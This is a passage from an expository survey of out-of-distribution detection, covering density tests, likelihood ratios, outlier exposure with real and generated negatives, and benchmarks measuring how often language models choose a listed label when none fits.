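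A variant of the test changes where the two limits lie. The typicality test places them at equal distances from the average, which is awkward if the scores of members are lopsided. Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, found that the scores of ImageNet photographs were. In their illustration, limits that reject 10% of members cut off 9.8% on one side and 0.2% on the other. Their two-tailed test cuts off the same share on each side. If u(x) is the share of training images with a lower density than x, and δ is the share of members that the test may reject, the rule is

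reject x when u(x) < δ/2 or u(x) > 1 − δ/2

It works on single images, but according to the appendix of *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, it performed almost the same as the typicality test.

The classifier behind this test is notable because density-based classifiers had rarely worked beyond small images. Mackowiak and colleagues trained a flow that maps each ImageNet category to its own normal distribution. A weight β sets how much the training rewards correct classification relative to modelling the images. To measure detection, they altered ImageNet photographs in 15 ways, for example by adding blur, static or artificial snow.

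| β | Correct labels | Average AUROC for altered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (density only) | – | 0.775 |
| 1 | 67.3% | 0.679 |
| 2 | 71.7% | 0.736 |
| 8 | 74.6% | 0.659 |
| 32 | 76.2% | 0.558 |
| ∞ (classification only) | 76.3% | 0.442 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 got 77.4% of the labels right with about half the computation. At β = 2 the classifier lost between five and six percentage points of accuracy but detected one type of static with an AUROC of 0.985 and fog with 0.965. For snow the AUROC was 0.309. In a test with an upper and a lower limit on density, a value so far below 0.5 means that the densities of snowy images were generally closer to the middle of the normal range than those of clean photographs.

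These figures say little about negative identification, because adding snow or blur to a photograph doesn't move it out of its class.

### Dividing by a background model

A test with two limits still relies on the density alone. A likelihood ratio uses a second model to remove the part of the density that has nothing to do with the known classes. (As shown earlier, choosing that second model amounts to assuming what junk looks like.)

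*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes a model trained to predict bacterial DNA sequences letter by letter. Its densities depended heavily on the proportion of letters that were G or C. That proportion ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria, and a sequence from an unknown species can score well just by having a favourable one. In pictures of clothing, the share of black background pixels had a similar effect, and its correlation with the log-density was 0.85.

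To cancel such effects, Ren and colleagues train a background model with the same architecture on damaged copies of the members. They replace each letter or pixel value with a random one at a rate μ, which worked best between 10% and 20%. The damage destroys the patterns specific to the known classes but leaves general properties such as the share of black pixels roughly intact. The score is

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p_b(x)

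where p_b is the density under the background model, and a low score suggests junk.

In a made-up example, a shirt covers 384 of the 784 pixels in one picture, and a handwritten digit covers 134 of the 784 in another. Both models assign a log-density of −0.1 to each background pixel and −3 to each digit pixel. For each shirt pixel, the main model, which has learned about clothing, assigns −2, and the background model assigns −2.5. The main model's total is −808 for the shirt and −467 for the digit, so raw density ranks the digit higher. Subtracting the background model's total gives a log-ratio of 192 for the shirt and 0 for the digit, which correctly ranks the shirt higher. In the real experiment, too, the log-ratios of digits clustered around zero and those of clothing were mostly positive.

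For the bacterial test, Ren and colleagues treated ten classes discovered before 2011 as known and 60 discovered after 2016 as junk. They cut the genomes into pieces of 250 letters, a common length for sequencing machines. The table gives AUROCs for this test and for the easier one with digits as junk.

| Score | Clothing against digits | Known against new bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.089 | 0.626 |
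| Likelihood ratio | 0.994 | 0.755 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.734 | 0.634 |
| Average of 20 classifiers | 0.857 | 0.695 |
| Distance to nearest class, relative to its spread | 0.942 | 0.525 |

With CIFAR-10 photographs as members and house numbers as non-members, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.095 to 0.930. The bacterial test is closer to practical use, and the ratio's results there are the best of any score but still not good. At a threshold that correctly classifies 80% of one group, the ratio misclassifies 47% of the other, compared with 66% for raw density.

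Ren and colleagues cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences come from unknown bacteria. Suppose the share is 70%, and the threshold accepts 80% of sequences from known classes and 47% of sequences from unknown bacteria. Of 1,000 sequences, the classifier would accept 240 of the 300 known sequences and about 330 of the 700 unknown ones, so more than half of the sequences it accepted would come from unknown bacteria. New bacteria genetically close to a known class were the hardest to detect.

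The method also needs some examples from outside the known classes in advance. Ren and colleagues used such examples, including bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, to choose the damage rate and other settings. These examples were different from those in the final test. They say that simulated examples also work for choosing the rate. If the rate is too low, the background model learns the same patterns as the main one, and the ratio no longer measures what it was meant to. The background model also fails if the rate is too high, because it no longer captures the general properties it should cancel.

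### Subtracting the compressed size

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) avoid the second model by estimating an image's complexity with an ordinary image compressor. They argue that complexity has too much influence on the density. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes one of their experiments, which starts from random noise and averages neighbouring pixels step by step to show that simpler images get higher densities.

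If L(x) is the size of the compressed image in bits per colour value and D is the number of values, the score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x)/D − L(x)

A high score suggests that the input does not belong to the class. A member should take fewer bits under a model trained on its class than under a general compressor, which makes its score low. A plain image takes few bits under both, so plainness alone does not lower its score. The next table combines the figures for the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 with compressed sizes made up for illustration.

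| Image | Bits under Glow | Compressed size (assumed) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3.46 | 5.5 | −2.04 |
| House number | 2.39 | 3.9 | −1.51 |
| Plain grey | 0.59 | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| Static | 15.77 | 8.0 | 7.77 |

The photograph now has the lowest score, as it should. The result for the house number depends on the compressor. Glow assigns the house number a higher density than the photograph, so its compressed file must be smaller by at least about 1.1 bits per value to compensate. An inefficient compressor might not produce a difference that large.

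Serrà and colleagues report that the score matched or beat existing detectors across a range of datasets, models and complexity measures. Unlike the ratio of Ren and colleagues, it has no settings to tune on junk inputs. But it corrects only for complexity. If a photo of an unfamiliar animal takes as many bits as one of a familiar animal, both under the model and when compressed, the two get the same score. This is likely in near OOD, since flows mostly learn local detail that all photographs share.

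### Scores from diffusion models

A detector can use a diffusion model to score an image without calculating a density. It adds noise to the image, has the model remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. A model trained on cats should restore a cat well and turn a bus into something more like a cat. In 2023, *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* said that all existing diffusion-based detectors relied on this kind of reconstruction.

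The amount of noise is hard to choose. With a little noise, the outlines of the bus survive and the model only has to restore fine detail, which it can do for many kinds of image. If the noise erases the original completely, the model generates a new cat, so even a genuine cat is replaced by a different one. A detector can combine several noise levels, but the model may still reproduce junk with familiar detail almost unchanged, as often happened with the textures in the 2025 test by Li, Lu and colleagues.

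Diffusion models also give a bound on the log-density, made up of the prediction errors at all noise levels. The 2023 paper found that the low-noise terms depend strongly on image complexity, so the old bias towards simple images returns. It proposed a likelihood ratio that corrects for complexity and reported results comparable to those of the best generative-model detectors at the time.

Trajectory scores use the whole path between an image and pure noise. The program records the model's estimate of the noise at each step, then summarises how large the estimates are or how sharply they change between steps. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) takes this approach. A path contains more information than a single restored image, but differences in fine detail can dominate the score here too. The resizing test that Bomatter and colleagues cited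 in 2026 is a reason for caution about all diffusion-based scores.

All these scores take more computation than a classifier, which needs one network pass per image. Suppose a diffusion model has 1,000 noise levels and a detector restores each image from ten of them (100, 200 and so on up to 1,000). Removing the noise one level at a time takes 5,500 passes. Moving 20 levels at a time reduces this to 275, and a trajectory score that follows one path at that pace needs 50. Measuring only the error in the predicted noise at the ten levels takes ten passes, but doing so separately for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories takes 10,000.

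The extra computation doesn't always produce a better detector. In the 2025 comparison by Järve and colleagues, the nearest-neighbour search, which needs no generative model, beat the diffusion density every time.

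## Training on examples that do not belong

A likelihood ratio requires one density model of the members and another of inputs in general. Developers can avoid building either by training an ordinary classifier on members and non-members, the latter usually called negatives or outliers. They collect these negatives from other datasets or produce them with a generative model.

### Two ways to use the examples

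The simplest design adds one output, a reject class, to a network with K known classes and assigns every negative training example to that class. The network rejects an input if the reject class has the highest probability, or if its probability passes a threshold.

Outlier exposure keeps the K outputs and instead trains the network to be undecided about junk. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed it for several kinds of model. For a classifier, the loss is

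L = E_members[−log f_y(x)] + λ E_junk[−(1/K) Σₖ log fₖ(x′)]

Here fₖ is the probability that the network gives class k. The first term is the usual penalty for wrong labels. The second compares the network's output for a negative x′ with an even spread over all the classes, and λ sets its weight. With ten classes, the second term reaches its minimum of 2.30 when each class gets 10%. If one class gets 91% and the others 1% each, the term rises to 4.15. After training, the classifier rejects an input if its maximum softmax probability is below a threshold.

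Both designs estimate a density ratio without modelling either density. Let p(x) be the density of the members, q(x) the density of the collected junk, and r the probability of the reject class. With equal numbers of members and negatives, training minimises −p(x) log(1 − r) − q(x) log r at each point. The minimum is at r = q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), so

r/(1 − r) = q(x)/p(x)

This is the likelihood ratio again, with the collected junk as the stand-in for p₀. With λ = 1, the ideal output under outlier exposure depends on the same two densities:

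f_y(x) = (p(x) p(y|x) + q(x)/K) / (p(x) + q(x))

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) similarly concludes that many methods that train on examples that do not belong estimate combinations of the same core quantities.

Suppose the two known classes follow normal distributions centred on −2 and 2, and the collected junk follows one centred on 6, all with a standard deviation of 1. With a perfectly trained reject class, the odds that an input at 10 is junk are about 50 billion to 1. An input at −10 is just as far from the known classes, but the odds that it is junk are about 4 in 10⁴², because none of the collected junk came from that side.

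The estimate also assumes that junk is as common after deployment as in training. If half the training examples are junk but only 1 in 1,000 deployed inputs is, a reject probability of 99% should be about 9%.

Outlier exposure and a reject class treat ambiguous members differently. With ten classes, outlier exposure gives a blurred pet that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog a maximum probability of 50%, even if nothing like it occurs in the junk. An unmistakable cat that is equally common among members and junk gets 55%, so the blurred pet looks more like junk. A reject class would give the blurred pet a 0% probability of being junk and the unmistakable cat 50%. Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2021) met this problem in *Dense open-set recognition based on training with noisy negative images*, where they labelled every pixel of a road scene. In their experiments, outlier exposure tended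 to raise false alarms along the borders between objects, where the right label is uncertain.

### Confidence far from the training data

Before outlier exposure, Lee and colleagues used the same even-spread target in what they called a confident classifier. They trained it on generated non-members close to the members and assumed that it would also be uncertain about everything farther away. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that this uncertainty usually doesn't extend that far.

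A network built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, computes a function made of linear pieces. Along any straight path away from the data, the raw output for each class eventually changes at a constant rate. If one class's output rises by 0.5 per unit of distance and the next by 0.3, the odds between them grow by a factor of e^0.2 per unit. If the odds start even, they reach about 7 to 1 after 10 units and 22,000 to 1 after 50. The network's confidence keeps growing this way unless classes tie for the highest rate, and nothing in the training enforces a tie.

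With a reject class, the growth of confidence with distance can be useful. If the reject class's score rises fastest in every outward direction, the network rejects inputs with more confidence the farther they are from the members. Vernekar and colleagues expect this when the negatives closely surround the members, but say they can't guarantee it.

A two-dimensional test compared both designs on two round classes centred 20 units apart. The training junk lay just outside the classes, and the test junk filled a square 100 units wide. The confident classifier was highly confident about many distant points, while the network with a reject class rejected the test junk. When the training junk also filled the square, both designs worked and neither was clearly better.

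The case for a reject class is weaker for images. Pixel values are bounded, so the proof does not apply directly, although a network can still become very confident within those bounds. Lee and colleagues had tried a reject class on images and got worse results. Vernekar and colleagues suspect that the generated junk caused this. They also acknowledge that experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, which used large collections of real junk, favoured the even spread.

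### Making images that do not belong

Lee and colleagues produced their junk examples with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. They also rewarded the generator for images that left the classifier undecided. Vernekar and colleagues repeated this in two dimensions and found that, even after much tuning, the generated points covered only part of the border around the members. Lee and colleagues' demonstration had worked better, but their classifier had already trained on suitable border points, the kind the generator was supposed to find.

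In *UQGAN*, Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann (2022) surround each class separately with generated examples. Their generator receives a class label and works in the compressed space of an autoencoder. When that space has few dimensions, an extra loss term spreads the generated points in different directions around the class. They report better detection than earlier GAN-trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

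Random noise is easier to produce as a source of negatives, but a network can learn to reject static without learning to reject anything else. Network inversion can turn noise into more useful examples. Developers first fill a "garbage" class with noise and train the network. A program then works backwards from each output to images that produce it. At first these images are incoherent even when the network assigns them to a known class, so the developers move them to the garbage class and train again, repeating the cycle until the reconstructed images start to resemble members. This finds junk that the network accepts, but it probably helps less with near OOD, because developers would take junk that resembles members as a sign that the process has finished.

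Diffusion models can produce more realistic negatives. *BOOD* uses Stable Diffusion, which generates images from a numerical representation of text. It first trains an encoder to place each photograph's features close to the representation of its class name. It then shifts the features in small steps that increase the classifier's error, and counts the steps until the predicted label changes. It selects the 5% of photographs that need the fewest steps and pushes their features slightly past the point where the label changes. Stable Diffusion turns these shifted features into 1,000 images for each of 100 classes. A network then trains on the real photographs and the generated images, with an added loss for telling the two groups apart.

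*GOOD* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts a diffusion model with a prompt for a known class, then adjusts the image at each step as the model removes noise. One type of adjustment lowers the classifier's combined raw score for the known classes, and another moves the image's features away from those of the training photographs. Because small adjustments leave the image too much like a member of a known class and large ones make it too easy to reject, *GOOD* combines images from 25 settings.

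In the tests, the images that did not belong were house numbers, scenes and textures for CIFAR-100, and plants, animals, scenes and textures for ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet categories.

| Known classes | Negatives | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | None (maximum softmax) | 80.2% | 0.765 | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | GAN | 87.4% | 0.692 | 70.1% |
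| CIFAR-100 | BOOD | 10.7% | 0.974 | 78.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | None (maximum softmax) | 48.1% | 0.900 | 87.6% |
| ImageNet-100 | GAN | 85.4% | 0.670 | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | BOOD | 35.4% | 0.924 | 87.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | GOOD | 17.7% | 0.963 | 87.2% |

The GAN's negatives made detection worse than using none and lowered accuracy by eight or nine percentage points. The two diffusion methods lowered accuracy by at most one point. However, much of GOOD's advantage comes from its scoring rule. With the standard score that other methods use, its negatives reduced the FPR95 from 48.7% to 30.8%, and GOOD's own score reduced it to 17.7%.

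That score combines the classifier's raw outputs with the distance to training features. It weights the two by comparing distances across the whole test set with those of held-out members. A road-sign reader that receives junk one piece at a time has no such test set, so the 30.8% is a fairer guide to what the negatives alone contribute there. On CIFAR-100, Gao and colleagues report an FPR95 of 19.5%, worse than BOOD's 10.7%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Gao and colleagues started with a network that was much better at detection.

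### Writing text that does not belong

Small changes to text are harder to control than small changes to an image, since replacing one word can change a sentence's meaning unpredictably. In *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, Xu, Ren and Jia (2022) have language models write new examples instead. They give GPT-3 the known labels and prompt it to continue the list. For tweets sorted by emotion, GPT-3 produced "curiosity" and "despair". They remove synonyms of the known labels and, to keep the test fair, the names of the classes held out as junk. They then give a smaller model, GPT-J, one example from each known class and have it generate examples for the new labels, 100,000 in all.

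Outlier exposure on these examples reduced accuracy on TREC-10, a collection of questions sorted by type, from 96.6% to 71.3%. Many of the supposed negatives belonged to known classes, including 50.5% of a sample written for a news dataset. Accuracy fell most on TREC-10 because it had only 2,800 real training examples, compared with 100,000 written ones.

Xu and colleagues therefore use a more lenient penalty,

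max(0, c(junk) − c(member))

where c is the maximum softmax probability. If the network is 60% confident about a negative and 90% confident about a member, the penalty is zero, whereas outlier exposure would still push the 60% down. With this change, accuracy on known classes fell by less than 0.2 points on any of the four datasets. The average AUROC for the held-out classes rose from 0.711 to 0.794. On one dataset, which asks for the relation between two entities in a sentence, it was still only 0.509.

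In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2 13B to classify text as acceptable, harmful or junk, with junk as the reject class. They used the larger Llama 3 70B to write the junk training examples. For near out-of-distribution (OOD) text, they showed it examples from the known classes and asked for related text outside those classes. For far OOD text, it first wrote a few examples of another kind of text, such as maths problems, and then used those as a guide to write more.

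The table gives the FPR95 for each kind of junk. The "no junk" column shows the best of four standard scores on a classifier trained only on members. That classifier labelled 92.0% of the online comments and 83.5% of the chatbot responses correctly.

| Known classes | Junk | No junk | Written junk | Real junk | Accuracy with written junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | Maths problems | 96.4% | 0% | 0% | 93.0% |
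| Online comments | Programming problems | 80.8% | 0% | 0% | 93.5% |
| Online comments | Film reviews | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% | 90.0% |
| Online comments | Another toxicity dataset | 83.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% | 89.3% |
| Chatbot responses | Maths problems | 24.5% | 0% | 0.2% | 82.0% |
| Chatbot responses | Programming problems | 34.6% | 0% | 0% | 81.6% |
| Chatbot responses | Other harms, first group | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% | 68.9% |
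| Chatbot responses | Other harms, second group | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% | 79.8% |

Training on written junk improved detection in all eight tests, but accuracy on the known classes fell in six of them, once by almost 15 points. Abbas and colleagues also tried a separate network that only decides whether an input is junk and leaves the labelling to the original classifier. With film reviews as junk, this network had an FPR95 of 8.1%, and the original classifier's accuracy stayed at 92.0%. But they wrote a separate set of junk for each test, so these figures apply only if a developer knows what kind of junk to expect.

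### Junk unlike the training junk

No collection of negatives can cover a space in which nearly everything is junk, so outlier exposure works only if what a network learns from some junk also applies to other junk. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) calls this a general expectation, and Hendrycks and colleagues report observing it in their experiments. Later results suggest that it holds much better for far OOD than for near OOD. The next table gives AUROCs from *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* for networks that classify CIFAR-100 photographs. The ranges for the reject class cover three scoring rules.

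| Junk | Outlier exposure | Reject class |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes (LSUN) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Static | 0.997 | 0.986–0.996 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.896 | 0.904–0.972 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.755 | 0.610–0.753 |

CIFAR-10 photographs match the members in size and style but show different kinds of objects. The scoring rule that did best on house numbers did worst on these photographs. Accuracy on known classes was about 77% with either design.

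Xu and colleagues' experiments with text show how much the choice of negatives matters when the training loss stays the same. In each case, the test examples that did not belong came from the held-out classes.

| Negatives used in training | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.711 |
| Unrelated Wikipedia text | 0.741 |
| Text written without suggesting new labels | 0.779 |
| Text written for suggested labels | 0.794 |
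| Text written for the correct held-out labels | 0.806 |
| Real examples of the held-out classes | 0.880 |

Giving GPT-J the correct labels added only 0.012, but replacing its text with real examples added another 0.074. Anticipating the right kind of outliers was therefore not enough, because GPT-J's examples still differed from real ones. With real examples, outlier exposure did better than the lenient penalty and reached 0.967.

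Abbas and colleagues measured transfer between kinds of junk more directly. They trained one classifier of online comments only on written junk resembling another toxicity dataset, and a second on real junk from that dataset. On maths problems, the first classifier's FPR95 was 41 percentage points higher than the second's. After they added written maths problems to the first classifier's training junk, it rejected programming problems perfectly without having trained on any. Training on one kind of junk can thus help a classifier reject another, but even far-OOD inputs are not automatically easy to reject.

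The position of junk within an input matters too. Bevandić and colleagues first trained on whole road scenes and whole negative images, and the networks did poorly on scenes with a single foreign object. Pasting negatives of various sizes into the road scenes fixed this. Their negatives came from ImageNet, which includes members of the known classes, such as taxis and trams. To limit the effect of these mislabelled examples, they kept roughly equal numbers of road scenes and negative images in each training batch, so correctly labelled members far outnumbered mislabelled ones.

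Benchmarks exaggerate the transfer if the training and test junk overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the two sets separate, and *Towards Trustworthy Dataset Distillation* (2023) treats this as a condition of a fair test. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) says that standard outlier exposure permits partial overlap, but the original experiments did not. Its own experiments follow a stricter rule than the original ones, training on near OOD data when testing on far OOD data, and vice versa. The stricter rule is useful because two collections with no image in common may still both consist of photographs of rooms. The diffusion methods have a less visible form of this problem, because Stable Diffusion was trained on a huge range of web images that may resemble the test junk.

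Li, Lu and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved detection of new kinds of object on most benchmarks. The size of the improvement depended on which outliers were used. But outlier exposure also significantly reduced accuracy on known classes, both in ordinary images and under changed conditions. A network trained to make low-confidence predictions for a wide range of unfamiliar images may also make them for a familiar object in an unfamiliar setting.

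### Negatives near the boundary

Defenders of synthetic negatives reply that the examples needn't cover the whole space, because a network may learn to reject everything beyond the known classes if the examples closely surround those classes. Vernekar and colleagues' reject class did this in two dimensions. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) offers evidence from photographs. It compares networks trained with three sets of outliers, testing them on Tiny ImageNet, which was not among those sets. Generated images close to the known classes helped most, ordinary CIFAR-100 photographs came next, and house numbers helped least, though still more than no outliers.

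This supports the claim that a model learns more per example from nearby negatives, but not the claim that they can enclose a class of photographs. In two dimensions, four evenly spaced points on a circle are enough to put one within 45 degrees of every direction. In the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour photograph, the same coverage would take more than 10⁴⁶² points. Real images vary in far fewer ways, and a network can generalise between directions, so useful coverage may need far fewer examples, though the number has to be found by experiment.

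*BOOD* reports some of the strongest results for negatives near a boundary. Its FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 10.7% when it took the photographs closest to the boundary and pushed their features across, compared with 44.3% when it chose photographs at random. But this boundary separates one known class from another. For the two classes on a line, it lies at 0, and negatives there would not help reject an input at 10. Enclosing the classes therefore can't explain why the method detects house numbers and textures so well. Its generated images may be varied enough to share features with other images that belong to no known class.

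The non-member examples used in training also have to be the right distance from the members. When BOOD generated images from the features closest to the boundary without pushing them across it, the AUROC fell to 0.078 because the network had learned to treat members as non-members and vice versa.

It is still unclear whether synthetic negatives are better than a large collection of real ones. Bevandić and colleagues concluded from experiments that diverse real negatives worked better, but those experiments predate diffusion models. The main comparisons for BOOD and GOOD include other synthetic methods and networks trained without negatives, but not outlier exposure on collected photographs. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still describes generating diverse and representative outliers as a key challenge.

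## Why language models pick a label when none fits

The classifiers described so far train on their known classes, and developers can add junk examples, collected or generated, to the training data. A language model that generates labels usually gets its classes in the prompt. It may sort bank messages into 77 categories in one request and choose among four answers to a chemistry question in the next, without having trained on junk examples for either list. But it can write "none of these" without any change to the network, and experiments since 2024 have measured how often it does.

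### From the prompt to a label

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The probability of a label is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. If "lost" has a probability of 0.01 after the prompt, and "card" has a probability of 0.2 after "lost", then the label "lost card" has a probability of 0.002.

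Software can turn these probabilities into a classification in several ways. With free generation, the model writes a reply and a program looks for a label in it. With label scoring, a program calculates the probability of each listed label and picks the most probable one. *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (2024) describes a common version for exam questions, in which the model is given the question once and a program compares the probabilities of the candidate answers, such as the letters A to D. With restricted decoding, the model writes the label token by token, but the software blocks every token that can't lead to a listed label and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Of these methods, only free generation allows an answer that isn't on the list.

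Suppose a bank's message sorter has four labels and receives the message "Do you sell umbrellas?" The probabilities below are made up.

| Text the model might write | Probability | Share among the four labels | Share with "none of the above" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.004 | 40% | 33% |
| exchange rate | 0.003 | 30% | 25% |
| lost card | 0.002 | 20% | 17% |
| close account | 0.001 | 10% | 8% |
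| none of the above | 0.002 | – | 17% |
| anything else | 0.988 | – | – |

"Refund" wins both times, although the four labels together have a probability of only 1%. The program does not calculate "none of the above" as whatever the other labels leave over, which would be 99%. The phrase competes as one more string, with only the probability that the model would write those particular words. If the prompt offered "unknown" instead, and that word had a probability of 0.006, it would win with 37.5%. (Real models read the whole list, so adding an option also changes the probabilities of the others.)

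Using the leftover 99% would not solve the problem. That share includes synonyms such as "money back" and every reply that starts with "This message", so it could also be large for a genuine refund request.

Restricted decoding can also choose a different label than label scoring would. Suppose "exchange" has a probability of 0.03 as the first token, mostly because the model might write "exchange or return", and "rate" has a probability of 0.1 after it. The software picks "exchange" over "refund" at the first step and must then finish with "rate", even though "refund" is more probable than "exchange rate" (0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003).

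Some newer systems, called decision models, return a probability for each listed choice instead of writing an answer, and the probabilities add up to one. Munot (2026) tested three of them in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*. When he removed the most probable correct choice from lists with several correct choices, the average probability of the next correct choice rose from between 0.11 and 0.19 to between 0.53 and 0.71, depending on the model and dataset. The probability rose only because a competing choice was gone. A high probability may therefore only mean that the alternatives are worse, as with the posteriors of a density-based classifier.

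A model that generates freely can avoid picking a label when none fits. If it writes out its reasoning before answering, and that reasoning rules out every label, "none" becomes a likely continuation. The mathematics of these models therefore does not force them to pick a label, and experiments are needed to find out why they do.

### Removing the right answer

An easy way to create an input that fits none of the options is to delete the correct answer from a multiple-choice question. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) did this for three tasks in a benchmark called KNOW-NO. MC-Test consists of questions about children's stories, with four options each. In BANK-77, the model sorts customer messages into 77 categories. In EquInfer, it chooses which of four equations belongs in a gap in a scientific paper.

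The benchmark uses three prompts for the questions without a right answer. One adds "none-of-them" to the options, one mentions it only in the instructions, and one gives no hint. Its summary measure averages accuracy with and without the right answer:

OmniAccuracy = ½ × (accuracy with the right answer listed + average accuracy without it)

| Task | Model | Right answer listed | Right answer removed | OmniAccuracy |
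|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-Test | GPT-4o | 98.7% | 67.3% | 83.0% |
| MC-Test | Claude 3 Opus | 98.3% | 57.4% | 77.9% |
| BANK-77 | GPT-4o | 69.4% | 3% | 36.3% |
| BANK-77 | Claude 3 Opus | 65.8% | 2.7% | 34.2% |
| EquInfer | GPT-4o | 44.7% | 1.6% | 23.2% |
| EquInfer | Claude 3 Opus | 55.4% | 5.9% | 30.7% |

Four people who answered MC-Test questions averaged 100% when the right answer was listed and 95.3% when it wasn't. On the version without a hint, they scored 93%, compared with 41.3% for GPT-4o. Some models also invented an option, such as replying "D. Rick" when the right answer, "Rick", was missing from options A to C. This reply counted as correct when there was no hint, but as wrong when the prompt had asked for "none-of-them".

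OmniAccuracy is hard to interpret on its own. A program that always answered "none-of-them" would score 0% with the right answer listed and 100% without it, for an OmniAccuracy of 50%, which is higher than any model's score on BANK-77 or EquInfer. Lack of knowledge also partly explains the low scores on these tasks. GPT-4o chose the wrong banking category for about 30% of messages even when the right one was listed, so it often had no way to tell when the right one was missing. EquInfer was especially hard for GPT-4o because GPT-4 had written the wrong equations, and the benchmark kept only sets in which GPT-4 had mistaken at least one of them for correct.

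Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, distinguish between not knowing the right answer and failing to reject wrong ones. They asked each model ten-option mathematics questions three times each with the right answer listed. They then removed that answer and told the model to reply ABSTAIN if no option was correct. A right answer would earn 4 points, a wrong one would lose 1, and abstaining would score 0. The last column below includes only questions that the model had answered correctly all three times.

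| Model | Right answer when listed | Wrong option chosen after removal | Same, on questions always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 11.0% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.3% | 31.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

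Lack of knowledge explains little of this, because the last two columns are close. Still, GPT-5 abstained on nearly nine in ten questions, so these results don't show that language models in general can't reject every option in a list. Qwen3-8B's figures are less certain, because only about 77% of its replies after the removal were usable.

Kim and Jung also found that deleting the listed answer sometimes leaves another correct answer among the options. One question asks for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots. The official answer is 1:04, but 15:60 is also an option. They excluded 119 of 1,237 questions for such problems or for errors in the official answer, and GPT-5's rate of wrong choices fell from 17.5% to 11.6%. About a third of its apparent failure rate came from faulty questions, so experiments with less careful filtering probably overstate how often models choose an option when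 none is correct.

Kim and Jung ran their newest models at low or medium reasoning effort and did not test the strongest systems available in October 2026. More reasoning might reduce the remaining errors, at least in mathematics, where a model can work out the answer and compare it with the list. On a smaller set of questions from many subjects, GPT-5 mini chose a wrong option 46.5% of the time, compared with 14.4% in mathematics. Kim and Jung warn that the two sets differ in more than subject.

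### When "none of the above" is correct

A second design replaces the right answer with "none of the above", so the model can reject the other answers by choosing a listed option. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models this way on MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects. As a control, they also replaced a wrong answer with the same phrase.

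| Model | Original questions | "None" is correct | "None" is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8% | 65.7% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.4% | 59.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.2% | 48.7% | 82.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2% | 20.6% | 76.0% |
| Average of 28 models | 73.8% | 35.0% | 67.4% |

The reported drop, a consistent 30–50%, fits most of the models if read as percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku scored below the 25% expected from guessing. In *None of the Others* (2025), which used similar questions in English and Spanish, accuracy fell by 10% to 92.5%, and several models again did worse than guessing.

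Students also find these questions harder. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment in which average scores fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was correct. The people in the KNOW-NO test did much better, but they were answering questions about children's stories. Language models are therefore not alone in losing accuracy on hard exam questions, though a score below chance suggests a bias against "none of the above".

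The wrong answers in exam questions are written to look plausible, so these questions resemble near OOD. The three decision models that Munot tested also received lists of unrelated choices, which are closer to far OOD. The table shows how often the models chose "none of the above" when it was the only correct choice.

| Choices on the list | Jev | Liquid d1 | GPT-6 Luna Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
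| Unrelated tools | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| Unrelated passages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Related passages | 84% | 88% | 79% |
| Related legal articles | 37% | 7% | 17% |

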